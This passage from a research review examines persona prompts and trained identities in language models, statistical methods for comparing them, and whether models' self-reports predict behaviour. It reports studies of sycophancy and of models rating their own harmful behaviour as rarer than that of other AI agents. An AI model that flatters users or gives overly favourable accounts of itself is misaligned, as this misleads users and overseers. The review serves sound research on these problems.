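Developers can also train a model to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that such training can make models less accurate and more sycophantic. Fitz and colleagues' highly agreeable persona, the closest equivalent among the prompts, had little effect on accuracy. Across their five models, it changed TruthfulQA scores by between −0.5 and +2.3 points and lowered MMLU scores by at most 2.0. The studies used different models and tests, and agreeableness isn't quite the same as warmth, so this is only a hint that training harms models in a way that prompting doesn't. To test this directly, researchers would have to give one model a warm prompt, train a copy of it to be warm, and ask both the same questions. They would also need a copy trained to be cold, as in the study by Ishikawa and colleagues.

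Bhattacharjee and colleagues used that kind of control in a smaller experiment. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or empathy, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a model judge that rewarded replies for showing the value, and a second copy with a judge that rewarded the opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies rewarded for showing the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, and the others did so 36.9% of the time. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points.

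The researchers chose these values expecting them to make a judge favour sycophantic replies. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. The scoring instructions also explain some of the effect. The language model that wrote these instructions was not told that the experiment was about sycophancy, but its instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A developer who only wanted a friendlier chatbot could unintentionally train it to be sycophantic this way.

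## Comparing identities without being misled by noise

Questionnaires, games, refusal tests and sycophancy tests all produce scores to compare, such as 62 out of 100 with one identity and 65 with another. The identity may have caused the 3-point gap, but so could the wording of the sentence that stated it, the choice of questions, or chance variation between runs. Running the same prompts thousands more times rules out chance, but not the wording or the choice of questions.

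### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What changes | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A selfish player or a generous one | Nothing, since this is the effect of interest |
| Wording of the identity | "You are a selfish player" or "You play only for yourself" | Write many versions of each identity |
| Wording of the test | The instruction, or the labels on the options | Use the same set of versions for every identity |
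| Item | The questions, dilemmas or requests in the test | Use many items, the same ones for every identity |
| Sampling | The random draw of tokens | Repeat each prompt |
| Model version | An update, or a different model | Name the version and test several |

If the items share a conversation, their order is a further source, which is why Tosato and colleagues shuffled them.

Sampling is the easiest source of noise to reduce and often one of the smallest. *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models* measured how differently models rate humans and AI systems on eight dimensions. When the researchers split the repeated answers to each prompt in half, the rating gaps from the two halves correlated at 0.98. Gaps from different prompt templates correlated at only 0.53 on average. Rerunning the same prompts would therefore have reproduced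 almost any result, including those that a new template would have changed.

The same study shows why thousands of calls are not thousands of independent observations. Single answers had a median intraclass correlation of 0.93, which means that about 93% of the variation lay between prompts and 7% between repeats of the same prompt. If $\rho$ is this correlation, $m$ repeats of one prompt tell a researcher as much about prompts in general as

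$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With $\rho = 0.93$, a thousand repeats are worth about 1.08 answers, so 10,000 calls spread over ten prompts amount to about 11 observations. Even for Phi-4-mini, the least consistent model at 0.53, a thousand repeats are worth only about 1.9.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers as much as changing the persona does. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave five personas to 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona, the instruction, the questionnaire item and the option symbols (such as 1–5 or A–E), and used every combination, giving 625 prompts per persona and item. On the BFI-44, answers to two equivalent prompts for the same persona and item differed by 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, depending on the model. Changing the instruction or the option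 symbols usually affected answers more than rewording the persona or the item. For some items, the four kinds of rewording together explained more of the variation in answers than the choice of persona did, even in the 14-billion-parameter models.

This comparison somewhat understates the personas' influence, because it sets the sum of four sources of noise against one source of signal. The personas were also everyday biographies, which may reveal little about someone's personality, as Schwager and colleagues acknowledge. A persona describing an extreme extravert would presumably have explained more of the variation.

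Newer and larger models seem less sensitive to wording. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whether they agreed with stereotypes. Across three wordings of the question, 10.5% of the answers changed at least once, compared with 6.3% across three identical calls, so rewording added only about four percentage points to the ordinary noise. In political questionnaires given to 26 models, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation across versions of the prompt. But models can differ from each other much more than two identities of one model do, so the same wording noise could still hide an identity's effect.

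### A statistical model that separates the sources

A mixed-effects model estimates the effect of the identity and the variation from other sources at the same time. For two identities, a simple version is

$$y = \mu + \delta I + u_w + v_q + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the score of a single reply and $\mu$ is the average score with the first identity. $I$ is 0 for the first identity and 1 for the second, so $\delta$ is the change in average score from the first to the second. The term $u_w$ is how much wording $w$ of the identity raises or lowers the score, and $v_q$ is the same for question $q$. The term $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise, mostly from sampling.

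Statisticians call $\delta$ a fixed effect because the researcher is interested in these two particular identities. They call $u_w$ and $v_q$ random effects because the wordings and questions are only a sample of those the researcher could have used. The software estimates how much results vary between wordings and widens the uncertainty about $\delta$ accordingly. If the researcher leaves out $u_w$, the software treats every call as a new test of the identity, which makes the estimate of $\delta$ look far more certain than it is.

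The simple version assumes that the identity has the same effect on every question. This is often false, as with the selfish proposers and responders in the ultimatum game, so the researcher should usually add a term that lets $\delta$ vary from question to question. Otherwise the result applies only to the questions in the test. The wording of the test can also have its own random effect. Language models are harder to treat as a random effect, because a study usually has only a few of them and they may share training data and methods. Reporting the effect for each model separately is clearer.

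### How many wordings are enough

Suppose two identities differ by 3 points on a 100-point score. The researcher has written $n$ wordings of each identity and averaged many calls for each wording. These averages have a standard deviation $s$ of 4 points between wordings of the same identity. The standard error, which indicates how far the measured difference is likely to be from the true one, is

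$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured difference. (The exact multiple is 2.10 for 10 wordings and 1.99 for 40.)

| Wordings of each identity | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cannot be estimated | none |
| 10 | 1.8 | −0.8 to 6.8 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 1.2 to 4.8 |

With 10 wordings, the data are compatible with no effect or with one twice as large as measured. With 40, the data show that the second identity scores higher, but the true difference could still be close to 1 point or close to 5. The researcher needs about 29 wordings of each identity to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

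A researcher who tests only one wording of each identity can't separate the effect of the identity from the effect of its wording, however many calls they make. Suppose single replies vary by a standard deviation of 10 points and the two identities differ by 3 points on average. A thousand calls per identity then give an interval of 2.1 to 3.9 for the difference, but that interval applies only to the two sentences tested. If other wordings vary by 4 points, two sentences that state the same identity could easily differ by 3 points.

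Pairing the wordings can make the comparison more precise with the same number of runs. The researcher writes templates such as "You are ..." and "Act as ..." and puts both identities into each one. If a template tends to raise both scores, its effect partly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. With 10 templates and a correlation of 0.5 between the paired scores, the interval in the example would narrow to between 0.1 and 5.9.

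Spreading a fixed number of calls over more prompts also helps. Gan and colleagues drew samples of 200 answers per model from their data and compared them with the full set. When all 200 came from one template, the model's bias score was off by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they came from random combinations of template and statement, the error was 1.9 points. The random samples also covered different tasks, perspectives and assigned roles, so varied wording explains only part of the improvement. To measure the effect of one role, a researcher would keep the role fixed and vary everything else. Wadi and Fredette, in *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also argue against relying on single samples, and the test of fifteen personas on refusals used random combinations for the same reason.

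### Writing wordings that mean the same

The calculation assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of ways to state the same identity. Ten sentences that differ by one adjective will vary too little and make the interval too narrow, while sentences that add new information will vary too much. *Say It Another Way* (2025) distinguishes format changes, such as capital letters, from paraphrases and from additions, such as examples or extra instructions. Only the first two are meant to preserve the meaning. Having several people write the wordings and others check that they mean the same thing reduces both problems.

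A complete paraphrase can also serve as a control. *models differ in identity propensities*, a post on how models rate different descriptions of what they are, included two versions of a description of the model as its trained parameters. The versions had the same content but entirely different wording and a different paragraph order. If models respond to meaning, both should get the same rating. In an ordinary identity experiment, the gap between two such versions gives a rough idea of how much wording alone can change the results.

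Searching for one ideal neutral prompt is less promising. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* found that asking for a justification reduced GPT-4's preference for the first option but increased GPT-3's. Both models are old, but in general a prompt that reduces a bias in one model may increase it in another.

Researchers who have finished an experiment can still rerun part of it with new wordings. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) found that a description of a person moved models' decisions against that person more often than in their favour. The researchers repeated the test on 20 dilemmas with six models and three new wordings, and the pattern held in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and wording. This check takes little effort and is fairly convincing for a difference in direction. However, at least one of the new wordings was very close to the original,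 replacing "Assume" with "Suppose for a moment", so a more different prompt might still change the result.

### When the settings decide which persona is best

Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested how far conclusions about personas depend on the rest of the prompt. They assigned 41 personas, among them a biologist, a Republican and a disabled person, to five Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered about 5,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, social situations and cultural norms. They answered every question as each persona in 48 settings, which combined four persona templates, four task templates and three temperatures.

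For each persona, the researchers calculated the average gap in accuracy between two settings. Across personas, this gap averaged 6.6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the task template generally caused more instability than changing the persona template or the temperature. Two of the four task templates called for only an answer, and the other two also called for an explanation. One template of each kind included an instruction to consider the persona.

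The set of questions a persona got right varied much more. For Qwen2.5-14B, the most accurate model, a persona that got a question right in at least one of the 48 settings got it right in all 48 only 47% of the time. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figure was 0.04%. This standard is very strict, because a model that guesses will get almost any multiple-choice question right at least once in 48 attempts.

Guerra-Solano and Li found that the personas with the highest and lowest accuracy differed between a stable and an unstable setting. In the stable setting, the system prompt contained only the persona's name, the model gave only an answer, and the temperature was 0. In the unstable setting, the model had to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity" and explain its reasoning with the persona in mind, and the temperature was 1. A study that used only one of these settings could have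 named a best persona for the task that would not have ranked first in the other.

Because the two settings differ in all three respects, the comparison doesn't show that the template alone changed the ranking. The templates also differ in more than wording. Telling a model to explain itself changes how it works out the answer, and telling it to stay true to a character encourages it to miss questions the character would miss.

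The ranking might also have changed without any of this. If 41 personas are about equally accurate, chance determines which ranks first, and a new setting will almost certainly produce a new winner. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) found that personas made "negligible and mostly random differences" on MMLU, the source of most of Guerra-Solano and Li's questions. It found clearer bias when the models graded a user's answer, and pronounced bias when they gave advice on salary negotiations. The unstable ranking is a good reason to distrust claims about the best persona for a knowledge test. It is weaker evidence about identities that have large effects, such as a selfish player in a dictator game. Reporting the gap between personas with an interval, instead of only their ranks, would show whether an identity has a large effect or the differences are mostly noise.

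### Showing that an identity makes no difference

A result is not significant if its interval includes zero, but that doesn't mean there is no effect, because a small enough experiment can miss even a large effect. In the example with 10 wordings, the interval of −0.8 to 6.8 includes zero, but the best estimate is still 3 points.

To support a claim that an identity makes no difference, the researcher can use an equivalence test. The researcher must decide in advance the smallest difference that would matter, say 2 points in either direction. The usual method then tests whether the difference is above −2 and whether it is below +2. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2.

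Suppose the measured difference is 0.3 points and scores again have a standard deviation of 4 points across wordings. With 40 wordings of each identity, the 90% interval runs from −1.2 to 1.8, so the researcher can say that any effect is too small to matter. With 10 wordings, the same difference gives an interval from −2.8 to 3.4, which is too wide to show that the identities are equivalent.

The limit should depend on the purpose of the study. A two-point difference in extraversion is unlikely to matter to anyone, but a developer may well care if a new persona makes a chatbot answer two more of every hundred harmful requests. Equivalence tests would be especially useful for control conditions. The toaster control of Chua and colleagues produced no significant change, and an equivalence test would have shown whether the data were precise enough to rule out a meaningful one.

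### Counting the comparisons

Suppose a study compares 4 identities with a baseline identity, using 4 tests on 6 models. That makes 4 × 4 × 6 = 96 comparisons. If no identity had any effect, about 5 of them would still pass the 5% threshold by chance. These false results may come in groups, because all four identities are compared with the same baseline. If the baseline wordings happen to produce a low score on one test, all four identities will seem to raise it.

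The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 96 would need a p-value below about 0.0005. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/96, the next with 0.05/95 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Both methods make real effects harder to detect, so it is better to name one or two main comparisons in advance and present the rest as exploratory.

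Agreement between models is weaker evidence of a real tendency when they all answer the same few items. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing plan. All seven leaned the opposite way from people. If the models were independent and had no real tendency, such agreement would occur less than 2% of the time. But they all answered the same five items, and a quirk in those items could have shifted all seven in the same direction. With the item as the unit of analysis, the p-value is about 0.049, and Holm's correction for the other biases in the study raises it to 0.197. The researchers therefore claim only a consistent direction.

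A researcher who tries twenty versions of an experiment and publishes the most interesting one has made twenty comparisons, even if the paper contains only one. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the reasonable choices for a single experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Nine models, three system prompts (one of which gave the model a human-like persona), three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers make 2,430 versions of the experiment. In a preregistration, the researcher publicly records these choices before collecting the data, so readers can see whether the choices changed later.

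### What a report of the experiment should state

- The exact model version, the dates of testing, whether access was through a website or a programming interface, and the settings for temperature and reasoning.
- The full text of every identity statement, baseline and test prompt, and where each one was placed.
- The number of wordings of each identity and of the test, who wrote them, and how anyone checked that they meant the same.
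- The number of items, the number of calls per prompt, and whether each item had a fresh conversation.
- The result of the manipulation check for each identity.
- The scoring method, with the number of refusals and unreadable replies under each identity.
- The main comparison and the smallest difference that would matter, with the date on which the researchers fixed them.
- The size of each difference with its interval, and whether the analysis treated calls, items or wordings as independent.
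- The total number of comparisons, including those that found nothing, and the method of correction.

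## Whether a model's description of itself predicts what it does

A careful experiment can show that a persona raised a model's agreeableness score, but the score is only a self-report. Someone choosing a persona for a chatbot wants to know whether the chatbot will give in to users or take risks with their money. If questionnaire scores predicted behaviour, a questionnaire would be an easy way to find out.

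### Twelve models, two questionnaires and five tasks

Han and colleagues gave twelve instruction-tuned models the Big Five Inventory and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which asks how well someone controls their behaviour in pursuit of a goal. They also measured five behaviours:

- Risk-taking is the number of cards the model turns over in the card task.
- For stereotyping, the model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups, such as Black and White.
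- Overconfidence is the gap between the model's confidence in its factual answers and their accuracy.
- For inconsistency, the model sees its own answer again and rates its confidence a second time.
- Sycophancy is how often the model changes its verdict on a moral dilemma when a user favours the opposite one.

Psychologists have linked all of these behaviours to personality. Extraverts tend to take more risks, for example, and people with good self-regulation tend to stereotype less. Han and colleagues checked whether the models' scores were related in the same directions, using the three neutral system prompts and three temperatures described in the opening section.

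Twelve models, six traits and five tasks give 360 possible links between a trait and behavior on a task. About 24% were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Counting all links, significant or not, some large models did better. Qwen3-235B matched the human direction in 82%, GPT-4o in 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 64%, but only the Qwen3 figure was clearly above chance.

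The test was hard to pass. The models had no personas at this stage, so each model's scores varied only with the neutral prompts, the temperature and chance. Even among people, whose personalities do differ, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. Detecting a correlation that small takes about 190 observations, and each model had 27 runs. The 24% is still well above the 5% or so expected by chance, so self-reports and behaviour did vary together more often than expected, but half of the time in the opposite direction to the human pattern.

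### Guessing the persona from the score

The researchers then gave the models an agreeable persona and tested sycophancy, and a self-regulated persona and tested risk-taking. They wrote each persona in three formats from earlier studies, with three sets of adjectives for each format.

Their analysis doesn't estimate how much the persona changed a score. It uses the score to guess whether the model had the persona:

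$$\ln\frac{P(\text{persona})}{1-P(\text{persona})} = \beta z + \text{controls}$$

Here $z$ is the score in standard deviations, and each extra standard deviation multiplies the odds that the model had the persona by $e^{\beta}$. For self-reported agreeableness, the main reported $\beta$ is 3.95, so each standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 52. For sycophancy, $\beta$ is 0.03 (p = 0.67), so the multiplier is 1.03. The table gives the range across the three formats.

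| Persona | Score used for the guess | β |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | Self-reported agreeableness | 3.6 to 4.4 |
| Agreeable | Sycophancy | −0.05 to 0.32 |
| Self-regulated | Self-reported self-regulation | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Self-regulated | Risk-taking | −0.14 to 0.20 |

The model's questionnaire answers revealed its persona, but its behaviour hardly did. This is partly because the persona descriptions use words such as "compassionate", which nearly state the questionnaire's answers. The sycophancy result also depends on the format, since a $\beta$ of 0.32 was highly significant.

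A $\beta$ of 0.03 with a p-value of 0.67 implies a 95% interval from about −0.11 to 0.17. If sycophancy scores are roughly bell-shaped, the interval rules out an average rise of more than about a sixth of a standard deviation. The effect could still be large in individual models, because the analysis pools all twelve and a rise in some could cancel a fall in others.

The choice of baseline matters too. Han and colleagues compared the agreeable persona with neutral prompts, but post-training had already made the models describe themselves as more agreeable. Comparing it with a medium or disagreeable persona would have been a sharper test. Fitz and colleagues found a clear rise in sycophancy when they used a medium persona as the baseline. It is also unclear whether a compassionate character should change its mind about a moral dilemma because a user disagrees, so a model could simulate one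 well and still keep its original answer.

### Asking about the behaviour itself

Most of the same researchers later asked whether the Big Five was too broad to predict behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, eleven models answered questions about the specific behaviour being tested, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully. The table shows how well these answers predicted behaviour and how well behaviour matched across the two settings.

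| Behaviour | Prediction, same conversation | Prediction, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

When the questions and the behavioral test were in the same conversation, specific questions predicted behavior far better than the Big Five, whose correlations with honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking were at most 0.07. But if a model has just written that it intends to resist pressure, that answer is still in its context when the pressure comes. When the questions and the test were in separate conversations, the answers no longer predicted sycophancy. The negative figures for stereotyping mean that models that stated stronger intentions to avoid bias showed more of it.

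For two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, the link between self-description and behavior stayed clearly positive when the two were measured in separate conversations. For the other models, a questionnaire about intentions would be a poor guide to how a deployed chatbot behaves, because its conversations don't include the questionnaire.

### A questionnaire about what chatbots do

Contreras used the 300 new items about chatbots' own habits to test whether the gap comes from using questions designed for people. The 25 models' answers to the agree-or-disagree statements grouped into five tendencies:

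- Responsiveness is adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- Deference is keeping to the request and withholding judgement.
- Guardedness is being cautious and declining ambiguous requests.
- Boldness is being original and opinionated.
- Verbosity is adding disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. Three model judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the replies, except those from their own developers' models, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. These are the correlations across the 25 models.

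| Tendency | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and model judges broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports did not closely match either group's ratings. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, because people and judges agreed most about that tendency. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

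Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so 25 models are too few to be sure of it. Self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a reply (0.12), so if the link is real, it has more to do with unrequested additions than with length.

In the responsiveness row, self-reports correlate at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. If Contreras had used only the judges, this part of the questionnaire would have looked valid. The difference is significant (p = 0.04), but only as a single uncorrected test, so it needs repeating. The judges' ratings still agreed with self-reports after controlling for length and formatting. This is another reason for persona studies to have people rate some of the replies.

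The study compares different models and gives none of them a persona, so it can't show whether a persona changes self-reports and behaviour together. Even if self-reports rank different models wrongly, a single model's self-report might still change along with its behaviour when it is given a persona.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether a model can predict in which situations it will misbehave more, for example on which school subjects it will most often abandon a correct answer when challenged. The study covered nine evaluations and twelve model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. When models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they were shown the exact test questions.

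Even that improvement seems to involve no self-knowledge. When shown the same questions, models did about as well (0.28) when they predicted the behaviour of capable AI agents in general, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did. Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. They put their own rate of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general. The frontier models were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

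### Personas that changed decisions

Other experiments found that personas do change what models choose. Yost and colleagues used situational judgement tests, which describe realistic problems at work and offer several reasonable actions for each. Employers often use these tests to select staff. Experts wrote 20 scenarios for police officers, and GPT-4.1 produced variations that differed in urgency, threat and other factors. Each scenario has six possible actions, one for each trait in HEXACO, a personality model similar to the Big Five but with honesty-humility as a sixth trait.

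The researchers collected about four million responses, mostly from the small model Gemma-3-4b, with personas based on eight types of officer. The "Avoider", disengaged from the job, chose the honest and humble action much less often (z = −5.42) and the outgoing action less often (z = −4.22). The cooperative "Reciprocator" chose the agreeable action more often (z = +2.02). Scores were stable over repeated runs.

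These standardised figures don't show how many decisions changed. In a separate breakdown, the scenario explained 38.9% of the variation in choices, and the average effect of the persona explained 3.8%. The remaining 57.3% can include persona effects that vary by scenario, so 3.8% probably understates the personas' influence. A model can also pick the action that fits its persona fairly easily, because each action was written to express a single trait. That may be why scores on this test correlated with HEXACO questionnaire scores at 0.25 to 0.35, well above the average in Contreras's study.

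*Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) found much larger changes in a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. An experimenter orders a participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer. The teacher doesn't know the shocks are fake. At 315 volts the learner pounds on the wall and stops answering. The table shows the average shock level at which the teacher stopped, over 50 runs per condition.

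| Model | No personality | Least agreeable | Most agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 |

With GPT-4o, every highly agreeable teacher stopped before 315 volts. Among people, however, more agreeable participants give stronger shocks. A likely reason is that agreeable people find it hard to refuse the experimenter, while the models treated "agreeable" as meaning kind to the learner. More conscientious people also give stronger shocks, but conscientiousness had no significant effect with GPT-4o.

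The same study varied the responder's personality in the ultimatum game. More agreeable responders accepted more offers, as more agreeable people do. More open responders accepted fewer, the opposite of the human pattern.

If a study counted only changes in the same direction as humans', it would class the Milgram result as a failure, even though the persona had a very large effect on GPT-4o. The experiment differs from most persona tests because the model continued a story about a character called The Teacher instead of playing the character itself. It may be easier for a model to write a kind character's refusal than to refuse when addressed directly.

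In *ActTraitBench*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured self-reports and behaviour on the same scale. Each of their eleven tasks requires a number, such as how much extra to pay for something, and then a short explanation. They kept only tasks on which Chinese participants' behaviour correlated with their questionnaire answers (correlations of 0.21 to 0.54). Fourteen models then played characters with a target score of 4 or 2 on a trait.

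Behaviour was further from the target than self-reports were in 12 of the 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, missed the target by 0.31 points on the questionnaire and 0.54 in the tasks. But a model that ignored the persona and always scored somewhere between 2 and 4 would miss by 1.0 on average. Misses in the tasks ranged from 0.32 to 0.92, so the personas influenced behaviour in every model, though very little in the smallest.

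### Why self-reports and behaviour differ

A persona may affect only the tasks that its words plainly concern. "Compassionate" is clearly relevant to whether to shock someone, but much less so to how to answer a user who disagrees. If so, a persona should work better when the prompt connects it to the task, and Yang and colleagues found that it does. They asked models to identify their assigned traits, decide which ones the situation involved, and plan how to act on them. This reduced the gap between self-report and behaviour by 21% on average and helped 12 of 13 models. Part of the benefit came from drawing attention to the persona, since a simple reminder achieved about four-fifths as much on seven models.

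Another explanation is that a persona changes a model's style more easily than its choices. If so, the text around a decision should change even when the decision does not. In the ultimatum game, selfish personalities changed the justifications but hardly changed the average acceptance rate. Personas also changed the tone of social media posts. Changes in style could have inflated the behavioural scores in *ActTraitBench*, where the judge read the written explanation along with the number. Scoring the numbers alone would show how much of the effect was style. The Milgram results count against a strict version of this explanation, in which personas change only style, because GPT-4o's teachers stopped giving shocks.

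*More Than Just Style* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting and training as ways to give four small Llama and Qwen models a preference for "Thinking" (logic and consistency) or "Feeling" (personal values and empathy), two Myers–Briggs categories. Prompts changed the models' questionnaire answers far more than training did. The share of Feeling answers was 87–96% with a Feeling prompt and 54–83% after training. The models' choices followed a different pattern. In one task, the model chose between machines that paid out rewards, and the researchers counted how often it picked the one with fewer past results.

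| Llama 3.2 3B | Chose the less-tested machine |
|---|---|
| Original model | 74.3% |
| Original model with Thinking prompt | 78.6% |
| Trained towards Thinking | 84.2% |
| Trained towards Feeling | 31.3% |
| Trained towards Feeling, with Thinking prompt | 66.3% |

The prompt barely changed the original model's choices, but it shifted the Feeling-trained model's by 35 points. A prompt can therefore change choices a great deal when it reverses an existing tendency, but the size of its effect on a questionnaire poorly predicts when this will happen.

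Post-training may also teach models to present themselves as a "helpful assistant" without making their behaviour match, as Contreras suggests. If so, different models should describe themselves in similar, flattering terms, which is what Blandfort and Pawar found. It should also be possible to alter a model's internals so that its self-description changes but its behaviour does not.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) used control vectors, the technique Cook and colleagues used on the dictator game, on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Vectors made from descriptions of risk-loving people changed self-reports in 31 of 40 comparisons and behaviour in none of 40. Vectors made from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 comparisons but had only weak effects on self-reports.

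Vectors made from direct instructions, such as to flip as many cards as possible, often changed both the model's description of itself and its behaviour. But only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained after the researchers removed superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. The vectors may have worked largely by making the model choose bigger numbers, so the result is weaker support than it first seems for the idea that an instruction works when it mentions the task.

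However, a model's description of itself sometimes matches its behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then called themselves risk-seeking. In another, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to give randomly chosen weights to the features of a decision, and it could then report those weights fairly accurately. Models may be able to describe a strong tendency that training has recently added, but not the many weak ones they already have.

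The remaining possibility is that the behavioural tasks are unreliable. Measurement noise weakens any correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{report}}\,R_{\text{behaviour}}}$$

where each $R$ is a reliability between 0 and 1. With a questionnaire at 0.9 and a task at 0.3, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.26. If this were the whole problem, self-reports should predict the reliable behaviours and fail on the others. Contreras found otherwise for guardedness, where people's ratings were reliable enough (0.62) to reveal a correlation of over 0.7, and the result was −0.14.

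Unreliability is a better explanation for sycophancy in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, where behaviour in one setting did not predict behaviour in the other. Noise can't be the only cause, though, because it would produce correlations near zero in each model, and Qwen 235B's was −0.96. This suggests that answering the questionnaire first changed how the model behaved.

Two tasks that are both described as tests of risk-taking may also measure different things. Kocielnik and colleagues used the card task and a game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but risks bursting it. A vector made from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so neither game measures a general willingness to take risks. Psychologists face a milder version of this problem because people's risk-taking also varies between areas of life.

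Persona effects may not carry over from one wording or model to another, which could explain why studies of different models disagree. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* measured how personas shifted forced choices in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Patterns estimated on one set of questions often predicted answers to new questions. But when the wording changed, re-estimating the pattern gave better predictions than reusing the old one in all six models tested, and patterns from other models did little to improve predictions.
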